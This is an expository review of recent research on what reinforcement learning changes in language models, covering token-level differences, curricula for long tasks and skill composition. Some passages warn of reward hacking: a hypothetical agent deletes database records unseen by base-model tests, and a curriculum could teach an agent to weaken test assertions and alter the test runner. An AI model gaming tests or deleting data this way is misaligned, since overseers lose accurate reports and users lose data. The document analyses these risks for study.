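If the base model has a careful mode, training mostly selects a pattern that the model already produced from beginning to end. When the decisions are independent, training has to assemble a pattern that the base model had in practice never produced in full. The trained agents could behave identically in both cases, so we can't tell from their behaviour alone which one happened.

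Base-model runs can help show whether decisions are independent or depend on the careful mode. If they are independent, the chance that the next one goes right stays at 10% however many have gone right before. With the careful mode, that chance rises from 10% to 17% after one success, 54% after two and 88% after three, because each success makes it more likely that the run is in that mode. In real models, habits probably link some decisions but not all of them.

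In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found something close to a careful mode by fixing the first two tokens of a base model's answer and letting the model write the rest. Olmo-3-7B, an open model with public training data, scored 42% on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500. Its accuracy rose to 78% when its answers began with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

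In the researchers' own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this "Okay" opening from 14% to 65%. When both models continued the same text, their predictions differed most at the first two tokens and only slightly afterwards. The mode came from a late stage of Olmo's pretraining, in which "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. When the researchers repeated a shorter version of that stage with "chicken" in place of "okay", starting an answer with "Chicken" gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% without the edit.

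So in this case, much of what looked like learning to reason was a change in how answers began. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the opening played a smaller role on harder problems. On 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

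They then let the base model write the answers but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, which recovered about 90% of the gain. These answers also began with "Alright", so the later tokens added 5.2 percentage points, more than the opening had. The researchers did not test the later tokens without the opening, so part of that benefit may depend on it.

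Simple rules could not replace the later choices. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at certain kinds of places reduced accuracy to 4.5%. The two studies used different models, problems and output limits, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But the second study's result is hard to explain as the model selecting a single mode at the start of an answer.

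### How few tokens change, and what happens when they are swapped

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of where these changes occur. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. One, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO, and the other with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in the probability of rare tokens.

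The researchers gave the base model and a trained model the same text, written by the trained model, and compared their predictions at every position. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed ln 2. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. On average, it was highest near the beginning of an answer and rose slightly again near the end, though large differences occurred throughout.

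They then swapped tokens in both directions. In one test, the base model wrote the answer except where the two models differed strongly; there the trained model chose the token. In the reverse test, the trained model wrote the answer and the base model chose the tokens at such positions. The counts below are averages per answer and include only swaps that changed the token.

| Problems and trained model | Trained model's tokens put into base-model runs | Resulting accuracy | Base model's tokens put into trained-model runs | Resulting accuracy |
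|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | from 8.2% to over 25% | 29 (5%) | from 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | from 8.2% to over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | from 44.8% to under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | from 5.3% to over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | from 12.7% to under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | from 5% to over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | from 32% to under 4.5% |

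A few dozen tokens were therefore enough to produce or remove SimpleRL's whole improvement, and DAPO's larger improvement required a few hundred. The tokens substituted from the base model mostly looked reasonable in context, but they led the trained model to wrong answers.

The endpoints are less surprising than they look, because if two models agree almost everywhere, swapping the tokens where they disagree turns one into a close copy of the other. In a more informative test, Meng and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of swaps and let the original model generate the rest. Accuracy changed gradually as they allowed more swaps, and *Sparse but Critical* reports measurable effects from just the first few. The gain was therefore spread over many decisions, as in the 20-decision example, rather than dependent on one crucial token.

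The same caution applies to a second study. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of base and trained models and found that their most probable tokens differed at only about 1% to 4% of positions. Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's at those positions reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. That match is guaranteed almost by construction, because both models always chose their most probable token, so a run corrected at every disagreement is the trained model's own run. The control is better evidence that the particular tokens matter, since random substitutes from the base model's 20 most probable tokens gave no improvement.

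Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among existing options and does not teach new capabilities. They found that the trained model's preferred token was nearly always among the base model's top five. Meng and colleagues found that, where the trained and base models differed strongly, over 80% of DAPO's first choices and over 90% of SimpleRL's were among the base model's top three.

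This is good evidence about individual tokens, but it doesn't establish the conclusion about whole sequences. An option with a probability of 10% will often be among a model's top five, but the probability of choosing 20 such options in a row is 10^-20 if the choices are independent. The probability is about the same for 38 tokens with a probability of 30% each. However, many different sequences can solve the same problem. Qwen2.5-32B already solved AIME 2024 problems in 8% of its attempts without any swaps, so success was not rare, whatever the probability of a particular solution.

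*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' individual actions and whole runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. It scored each action by its negative log-likelihood under the base model, which is higher for less expected actions. The trained agent's actions averaged 12.20 and the base agent's 10.25, and the two ranges overlapped substantially. But over a successful run by the trained agent, the log of the ratio of the run's probability under the trained policy to that under the base policy reached about 228, a factor of about 10^99. For successful runs by the base agent, the log ratio was 26.

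The figure of 228 covers the exact wording of the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and much of that wording may not affect the result, so the figure does not mean that the base model's chance of success was 10^99 times smaller. In the successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined, about three-quarters of the tokens taken from the trained model were ordinary changes of wording, such as paraphrases. The measurement does confirm that a complete run can be extremely unlikely under the base model even when each action looks familiar on its own. It is still unclear how much of that difference consists of useful decisions.

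### Situations the base model rarely reached

Changing an early decision also changes which decisions the model faces later. In the independent version of the example, the base model's first ten decisions are all useful in one run in ten billion, compared with 90% of runs for the trained model. From then on, the trained model mostly acts in situations that the base model almost never reaches.

Suppose the twentieth useful decision gives the agent write access to a live customer database. Suppose also that an agent with this access deletes records without a backup half the time, and the reward ignores this. The base model would almost never delete records, because it would almost never get that far. The trained model would delete records in about 41% of runs. Training would not have reinforced the deletion or changed its probability once the agent has access, so that step would add nothing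 to the KL divergence.

A million test runs in which the base model deleted no records would be very weak evidence about the trained agent, because none of them would have reached the database by the agent's route. With the careful mode, about 3,600 of the million runs would have reached the database, and about half of those would have shown the problem. So how much a developer can learn from earlier tests also depends on whether training selects a pattern or assembles one.

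*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on how quickly such a shift can grow. The paper studies mismatches between the model that generates training samples and the model being updated, but the mathematics applies to any two policies. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two policies at any token, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of next tokens. The distributions of contexts they reach at token t then differ by at most (t − 1)ε. If ε is 0.005, this limit reaches its maximum of 1 at token 201. The real shift may be much smaller, but by then the limit no longer rules out the two models reaching entirely different contexts.

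They also prove that the average divergence can be small even when the divergence in a particular context is large. Suppose the generating model reaches one context with probability p, and the policies differ by 1 nat there and nowhere else. The divergence for the whole sequence is then p nats, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. When the base model generates the text, an average over its runs is therefore a poor measure of how much training has changed behaviour in contexts the base model rarely reaches.

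Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows how strongly context can affect a model whose parameters have not changed. The base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens. When about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, the answers averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504. The base model still wrote the rest, but those few tokens led it to write nearly twice as much as it did alone.

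The base model's behaviour in ordinary situations is still some evidence, since a model uses the same parameters everywhere and often treats similar situations alike. Developers can also place the base model in a history it would rarely reach alone and see what it does next. Fujikawa and colleagues compared eight models on a shared set of recorded trajectories in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. The distances between pairs of models ranked them in almost the same order as the KL divergence measured from the models' own runs, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but overestimated that divergence by a median factor of 7.5.

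The choice of histories can even reverse a comparison between two models. Zhu and colleagues gave base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B the same intermediate states, half from each model's runs. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of states in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling through the ice. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. From the coding states with an inserted mistake, the trained model went on to complete the task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model. The benefit of training was concentrated after mistakes and late in a run, whereas the 20-decision example assumes that every decision improves. Tests that covered only ordinary early states would have missed this benefit.

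## How training reaches sequences too rare to be sampled whole

An agent that makes each of 20 independent useful choices 10% of the time, like the database agent before training, makes all 20 once in 10^20 runs. At a billion runs a second, the first success would take about 3,000 years. Until then every run would score 0, even one with 19 correct choices, so outcome reward alone cannot teach the agent that sequence.

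The arithmetic of amplification can hide this problem. Under the multiplicative rule with a step size of 0.1, the log-odds of the full sequence would rise from about −46 to 0 in about 460 steps. But that rule gives only the average update, and even with a million trajectories per step, the chance that the untrained agent would succeed once in 460 steps is about five in a trillion. Something has to make the sequence less rare before reward can act on it. (A base model with a careful mode avoids this difficulty, because some of its runs already succeed.)

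### One decision at a time

Suppose the developer starts with a shorter task that needs only the first decision, or gives a partial reward for getting that decision right. The agent succeeds in 10% of runs, and training raises this to 99%. The next task needs the first two decisions. The agent now makes the first correctly 99% of the time and the second 10% of the time, so 9.9% of its runs succeed.

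Once the agent has learned k − 1 decisions, it needs 10/0.99^(k−1) runs on average to produce its first success with k. That is 10 runs at the first stage and only 12.1 at the twentieth. Adding up all the stages gives

Σₖ 10/0.99^(k−1) ≈ 220, for k from 1 to 20

The agent needs about 220 trajectories in total to reach the first success at every stage, compared with 10^20 to reach the full sequence directly.

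Learning takes much longer than finding a first success. Under the idealised GRPO rule with a step size of 0.1, raising one decision from 10% to 99% takes between about 125 and 300 updates, depending on how often the earlier decisions still fail. All 20 stages take about 4,500 updates, or roughly a million trajectories at 256 per update, which is a feasible training run.

Staging works because each round of training samples from the current model, not the base model. If the developer instead sampled a trillion runs from the base model, the best would probably get 15 of the 20 decisions right. After ten stages, the trained agent gets the first ten right in 90% of its runs, and further training starts from that agent.

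The calculation relies on the generous assumptions that every stage has a suitable task or reward, that the agent keeps what it has learned, and that it has a 10% chance of making each new decision correctly when that decision first matters.

### Rewards for intermediate items in Minecraft

An early example of staging comes from Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to make a diamond pickaxe using an ordinary mouse and keyboard. Making one usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions.

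The researchers first trained a model to imitate about 70,000 hours of online video of people playing. The videos did not show which keys the players pressed, so a second model, trained on about 2,000 hours of play with the key presses recorded, inferred them. The researchers then trained the first model with reinforcement learning for about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, rewarding it for each item on the way to the pickaxe, such as logs, planks, a furnace and an iron ingot.

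An agent that started from random parameters earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. Even when facing a tree, an agent must choose the attack action 60 times in a row to collect one log. Baker and colleagues put the chance of a random policy doing this at (1/2)^60, or about 10^-18.

The imitation model could collect logs and made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the human players, but it got no further towards the pickaxe. The researchers fine-tuned it on videos of the first minutes of new games, which improved its existing behaviours but added no new ones. After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, collected diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The corresponding rates for human players given the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%.

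Two further runs stalled. When reinforcement learning started from the general imitation model, without the extra fine-tuning, the agent learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces but never to smelt the ore. The researchers think the model was too unlikely to try smelting even when it had the materials. In the other run, they removed a KL penalty that tied the agent to the imitation model. The agent stopped progressing after about 100,000 episodes and made only the earliest items. They suggest it forgot the later skills while learning to collect logs and make planks. So a penalty that limits change can help an agent learn a long sequence by preserving skills that have not yet earned reward.

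The developers knew the steps to the pickaxe and rewarded the agent for each item along the way. The experiment therefore shows what a pretrained agent can learn with partial rewards, but not what it would have found with a reward for the pickaxe alone. Later researchers have trained language models in stages while rewarding only the final answer.

### Chains of school problems

*H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) builds longer tasks by chaining problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In one chain, the model works out that a babysitter earned $10. The next problem uses that number to set the price of a wallet and asks how much more money the buyer needs, which is $5. The third problem uses the 5 as the number of pages in a letter and asks how many pages someone writes in a year. The model earns a reward only for the last answer, 1,040.

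They trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with Dr. GRPO. The model trained for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. Each stage started from the best version of the model from the previous stage. The table gives the resulting percentage accuracy on test chains. The three alternatives used the same amount of computation as the curriculum, and no model trained on chains longer than five.

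| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Even mix of lengths 1 to 5 | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum from 1 to 5 | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

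Each stage of training made successes at the next length more common, which gave the next stage more successes to reinforce. Training on chains of up to three raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, before the model had trained on any chains of that length. Training on chains of up to four then raised accuracy on chains of five from 3.6% to 9.2%.

Training on single problems hardly helped with chains, because a chain also requires the model to carry results forward. If errors were independent, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems would solve 68.5% of two-problem chains, but the starting model solved only 35.1%. In one example, it mistook a price of $20 for a number of packs and carried the wrong number into the next problem.

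On chains of six to eight problems, lengths not seen in training, the curriculum-trained model outperformed both the starting model and the model trained on single problems, even when each had 128 attempts per problem. Motwani and colleagues conclude that it had learned new capabilities. The evidence for this is modest, because 128 attempts will reliably produce a success only if each attempt has more than about a 2.3% chance of succeeding. Their printed test prompt also specifies when to substitute each answer into the next problem, so the model had to follow a long plan but not devise one.

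The improvement extended to another model and to unchained problems. A curriculum of chains up to length three raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B Instruct on chains of two from 11.8% to 35.3%. The Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 5.1% to 10.5% after curriculum training, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. *R-Horizon* also reports that training on chained problems gives substantially better multi-problem performance than training on single problems.

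### Why the curriculum needs fewer samples

Motwani and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which qⱼ is the chance of getting step j right when all the earlier steps are right. The chance of completing H steps is the product

s_H = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_H

If only complete successes earn a reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of the estimated gradient is proportional to N × s_H, where N is the number of trajectories in the batch and s_H is the probability of completing all H steps. When each step starts with a success rate of about α, s_H is about α^H. The batch must therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps, as (1/α)^H, to keep the signal usable.

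Their idealised curriculum moves on only when the current step succeeds with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small enough that (1 − ε)^H reaches the developer's target for overall success. The batch then needs to grow only as 1/ε, which is proportional to H. For 20 steps and a target of 82%, ε is 1%, which matches the 99% reliability in the staging calculation. Ignoring constant factors, the batch falls from about 10^20 trajectories to about 100. They prove that rewarding every step gives the same scaling, which helps explain why Baker and colleagues' item rewards worked.

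The theorem assumes that each step has its own parameters, that the model does not forget earlier steps, and that no step starts with a success rate near zero. Real training met these conditions only loosely. Training moved on from chains of two when the language model was solving just 56% of them. The theorem explains why staging can help, but it does not account for every result in the table. The analysis implies that training on an even mix of lengths should be about H times slower than a curriculum, but in the experiment the even mix left the model worse than it was before training.

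### Habits the starting model needs

Staging helps only if the agent has some chance of making the next decision correctly. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied what this requires in mathematical reasoning. They applied the same reinforcement learning to two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

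Before this training, Qwen already checked results, backtracked from failed approaches, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target much more often than Llama did. To find out whether these habits caused the difference in performance, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits, fine-tuned the models on those solutions, and repeated the reinforcement learning. With this priming, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

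Llama improved just as much when the priming solutions displayed the habits but were all wrong. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with placeholder text of the same length, its score stayed at about 30–35%. So the gain came from the habits themselves, rather than from correct or longer answers. After priming with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two.

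Similar habits in ordinary training text had a comparable effect. The researchers continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these habits, and reinforcement learning then brought it to about Qwen's level. The same amount of mathematical text with few of these habits led to only limited improvement.

These controls are strong evidence that the habits matter in Countdown, where solving a problem mostly means trying combinations and rejecting them. They do not show that other tasks need the same habits, and the unprimed Llama still improved. But they do show that training can build on a general habit that has not yet led to any correct answer, rather than on a rare complete success. A developer who counted only correct answers would miss such a habit.

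### Where the process stops

Even methods designed for sparse rewards can fail when a model never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and asked for the path from the centre to a given endpoint. With ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never found the path during training, either with Dr. GRPO or with three methods meant to extract more information from attempts or make them more varied.

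Two of these methods score each intermediate step by how much it improves a model's success rate when the model continues from that point. If no continuation succeeds, every step gets the same score. Prakash and Buvanesh had a stronger helper model, which could solve many of the graphs, write the continuations for one of the methods. This produced informative scores for at least half of the steps, but the model being trained still did not learn and often output repeated characters.

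Changing the tasks succeeded after changing the algorithm had failed. When half of the training problems were smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large ones using Dr. GRPO alone. *What Broke & Why* describes a run that earned no reward for 156 steps, then began to improve after its developers gave it an easier starting task. In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a minimal model of an agent learning to intercept a target. They found that curricula made little difference when informative rewards were frequent, but were sometimes necessary for learning when such rewards were rare.

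Easier tasks can also teach the wrong method. When Prakash and Buvanesh used graphs with only two branches as the easier half, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which doesn't work on graphs with ten branches. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list and never learned to backtrack. Mixing all the graph types worked, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance which easier task will help.

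A model can be rewarded often and still learn nothing about which steps are right. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out that in the parity task every wrong procedure gets the answer right half the time, so a procedure with one wrong step earns no more reward than one with many. The models described earlier that learned parity had already seen worked examples. Outcome reward is much more informative in tasks where each additional wrong step makes a correct final answer less likely.

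Finally, the jump in difficulty from one task to the next may be too large. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, trained models to multiply numbers of various lengths and rewarded only the exact product. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 updates when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. Its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates when it was trained only on five-digit numbers.

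Mixing lengths in one training run could overcome this barrier without a planned order. When the lengths were close together, such as every length from three to nine digits, the model learned the easier ones first and each harder one soon afterwards. When the gaps were wide, as with 4, 10 and 18 digits, there was a long plateau between lengths, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero throughout. The failure of the even mix in Motwani and colleagues' experiment also shows that mixing does not always work.

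Huang and colleagues explain the plateau with a simplified transformer that already knows how to perform each single step and must learn to apply them in order. The gradient from problems of length L is roughly proportional to Δ^L × (1 − Δ), where Δ measures how strongly the model favours the correct next step at that length. Short problems provide little gradient once the model has mastered them, because 1 − Δ is small, and long problems provide little while Δ^L is tiny. If the lengths are close together, the longer problems begin to contribute before the shorter ones stop.

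A mixture of easy and hard tasks can act as an unplanned curriculum, so it could also teach an agent unwanted behaviour in stages. For example, some coding tasks might reward an agent for weakening one assertion in a test, while harder ones reward it only if it also changes the program that runs the tests. An agent that had learned to weaken assertions on the easy tasks would then discover the combination far more often. None of these experiments tested this, but the mechanism does not depend on whether developers want the behaviour.

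A flat reward curve does not show whether a gap is merely wide or impossible to cross. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to change the task if the first few steps produce no rewards, which is sensible for a run with only one level of difficulty. When a run mixes levels, however, Huang and colleagues' theory predicts that reward on a harder level can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, because training on easier problems meanwhile strengthens the steps that the harder ones need.

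## How separate skills are combined into new procedures

In the curricula described so far, training made each step of a long sequence reliable, but the model still took the steps one at a time. Training can also merge steps into a shorter procedure that the model never practised. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented language and checked every step it wrote, so that they could tell whether such a procedure was new.

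### A language with a length limit

The language has 20 letters and a fixed set of rules for replacing each letter with a longer string. Suppose the rules allow b to become dff, c to become ae, and a to become bc. Each string belongs to only one letter, so the rules also work in reverse, and dff always contracts to b. Reducing dffae to a single letter takes three contractions:

dffae → bae → bc → a

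For pretraining, the researchers generated chains of 5 to 50 random moves with no goal. Each move applied only one rule, once, in either direction.

In reinforcement learning, each problem was a word made by expanding a target letter several times. The model had to reduce the word back to that letter, writing out its steps within 256 tokens. Reducing the word one contraction at a time fits within this limit at difficulty 1, but is one contraction too long at difficulty 2, two too long at difficulty 3, and so on up to difficulty 5. Training used only difficulties 1 to 3, with 60% of the problems at difficulty 1. The reward was 1 if the steps had the right format, followed on from one another and ended at the target letter, whether or not each step obeyed the rules.

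Beyond difficulty 1, the model therefore needs shortcuts. A *macro contraction* combines several dependent contractions into one step, as in bae → a. A *parallel contraction* does the same for independent contractions, as in dffae → bc. Abdulsalam and colleagues call any other shortcut *spurious*, because it breaks the rules.

They tested the pretrained model on 80 new problems, 16 at each difficulty. The table gives its pass@k, the percentage of problems it solved at least once in k attempts.

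| Attempts per problem | All | Difficulty 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.25 | 50 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 13.75 | 50 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 17.5 | 62.5 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 |

At difficulties 4 and 5, the model failed all 32,768 attempts, so its average success rate was very probably below one in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at these difficulties within 16 attempts, although it had never trained on them. Its solutions were practically new in the sense defined earlier.

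The model's early successes relied mainly on single contractions, which training made more reliable. Macro contractions started to become more common around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions came later still. The model discovered new macro rules fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end of training, it had already used most of the macros it wrote at an earlier checkpoint, so it had built up a stock of shortcuts and no longer depended on finding one by luck each time.

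The mixture of difficulties probably acted as an unplanned curriculum, since the pretrained model could already solve many of the difficulty 1 problems.

### What pretraining had to supply

Whether shortcuts appeared depended on how the random pretraining chains were arranged. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied a weight that favoured contractions over expansions. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, a weight of 1 gives the contraction a chance of 1/4, and a weight of 4 raises this to 4/7. A higher weight makes contractions more common and makes them occur in runs.

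To separate these effects, the researchers built a data set with as many contractions as a weight of 2 produces, but with fewer in succession. The model pretrained on it behaved like one pretrained with a weight of 1, which never reliably developed shortcuts. Models pretrained with higher weights developed more shortcuts, and developed them earlier. So the model needed practice at contracting several times in a row, not just many contractions overall.

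This result suggests that the macros were only partly new. No pretraining example contained a macro, but the useful pretraining data contained the same reductions written out in full. Reinforcement learning compressed a pattern that the model had already learned.

### The same effect in a pretrained language model

The results with invented letters could also mean that the model had only memorised a list of rewarded rewrites. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on Boolean circuits. A circuit is a list of gates that combine true and false values. An XOR gate, written ⊕, outputs true only when its two inputs differ, so B ⊕ B is always false and A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) is just A. A model can simplify this expression one gate at a time or collapse both gates in a single step.

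Qwen3-4B's pretraining data surely included Boolean algebra. To limit the model's use of that knowledge, the researchers replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens and taught the tokens' meanings through examples that removed one gate at a time. They then trained the model using GRPO, with a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens.

Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit. It rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four levels beyond the limit. The researchers counted a solution only if every step was valid. Every solution beyond the limit used at least one macro.

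Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not succeed by repeating a memorised string. Training required two macros. The model correctly applied one on all 20 test circuits where it was relevant, and the other on all 22. It also simplified X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) to X on 7 of 9 circuits, which training never required (∨ means "or", ⊕ means "exclusive or" and ∧, used below, means "and"). But it did not use the absorption law, which reduces (X ∧ Y) ∨ X to X, on any of the 11 circuits that allowed it.

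The three successful macros all remove a part of the circuit whose value is constant, whereas absorption does not. The model had therefore learned an operation general enough to cover a closely related case, but no broader skill at simplification. The failure on absorption is also mild evidence against the idea that GRPO merely revived textbook knowledge, since textbooks teach absorption as a standard law.

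### Why failed attempts help to select good steps

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which, like STaR, trains the model only on its own successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving, most of all on the hardest problems. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning wrote plenty of shortcuts, but a large share of them were spurious.

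The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why. Suppose n of the G attempts at a problem succeed. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of √((G−n)/n) and each failure an advantage of −√(n/(G−n)). Now take any feature of an attempt, such as a particular shortcut, that appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain it gives

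k₊√((G−n)/n) − k₋√(n/(G−n)) = √(n(G−n)) × [k₊/n − k₋/(G−n)]

The factor in front is always positive. The push on a feature is therefore proportional to its share among the successes minus its share among the failures. (This is the covariance in the Price equation, applied to one group.)

In a hypothetical group of 16 attempts with 4 successes, a useful macro appears in 3 successes and 2 failures. Its contrast, the share of successes containing it minus the share of failures containing it, is 3/4 − 2/12, or +0.58, so GRPO reinforces it. A spurious rewrite appears in 1 success and 6 failures. Its contrast is 1/4 − 6/12, or −0.25, so GRPO suppresses it. Rejection fine-tuning discards the 12 failures and imitates everything in the 4 successes, including the spurious rewrite.

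That comparison makes imitation look worse than it is on average. The spurious rewrite appears in 25% of the successful attempts being imitated but in 44% of all attempts, so a model that matched the successes exactly would use it less than before. Abdulsalam and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning moves the model in the same direction as the policy gradient, so the difference between the two methods has to come from limited samples.

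Their runs used groups of only four attempts. If one attempt succeeds and all four contain the same spurious rewrite, the contrast is 1 − 1 = 0, so GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages the rewrite, while rejection fine-tuning still trains the model to produce it. Over thousands of updates, rejection fine-tuning could plausibly teach a model many useless steps that happened to accompany success. The derivation ignores clipping, the KL penalty and parameter sharing between contexts, so it supports this explanation but does not prove it.

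GRPO also favours steps associated with reward, whether or not they are valid. In the grammar, these were mostly the valid steps, presumably because an invalid rewrite usually leads to a word that the model cannot reduce to the target. In a coding task where editing the tests earns the reward, GRPO would favour editing them.

### Practice on the parts is not enough

In several studies, reinforcing skills separately seldom taught a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on individual mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each one but mostly failed on problems that needed two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested operations on data structures such as arrays and search trees. Models trained on sequences of insertions and deletions improved on both sequences and single operations.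 Those trained on single operations improved on them but gained little on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions.

He and colleagues offer two reasons: errors compound over a sequence, and an early error puts the model in a situation that single-operation training never covered. Their hardest task required the model to work out separate branches and then merge the results. All the models performed the individual operations almost perfectly, but models trained only on those operations soon fell to nearly zero on the whole task as the problems grew.

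When the training tasks do require combining skills, the benefit can extend to longer combinations, as the chained school problems in *H1* showed. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports the same effect for other mathematics problems. Training on pairs of linked problems instead of single ones raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% in a 30-billion-parameter one.

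Some combinations are easier to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution to the Countdown number game as a tree of smaller calculations. Models learned shallow trees that split the work evenly before deep, lopsided ones. They also solved problems whose trees had shapes not seen in training, so they were reusing parts of solutions, not just whole templates.

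### Can reinforcement teach composition from nothing?

Researchers disagree about whether a model that knows only the parts can learn to combine them through reinforcement alone. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the strongest evidence that it can. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 operations on strings, such as removing vowels, under meaningless names like func_16. The model then had to predict the output of nested calls, such as func_2(func_16(x)), without seeing the definitions. They tested it on functions they had kept out of the reinforcement learning stage.

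Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on two nested functions and near zero on three. Reinforcement learning on nested pairs brought accuracy on new pairs to 64%. It also raised accuracy on three nested functions from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs reached only 15% on pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on three nested functions.

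The errors changed too. On three nested functions, more than half of the answers from models without reinforcement learning on pairs ignored the nesting. After that training, none did, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

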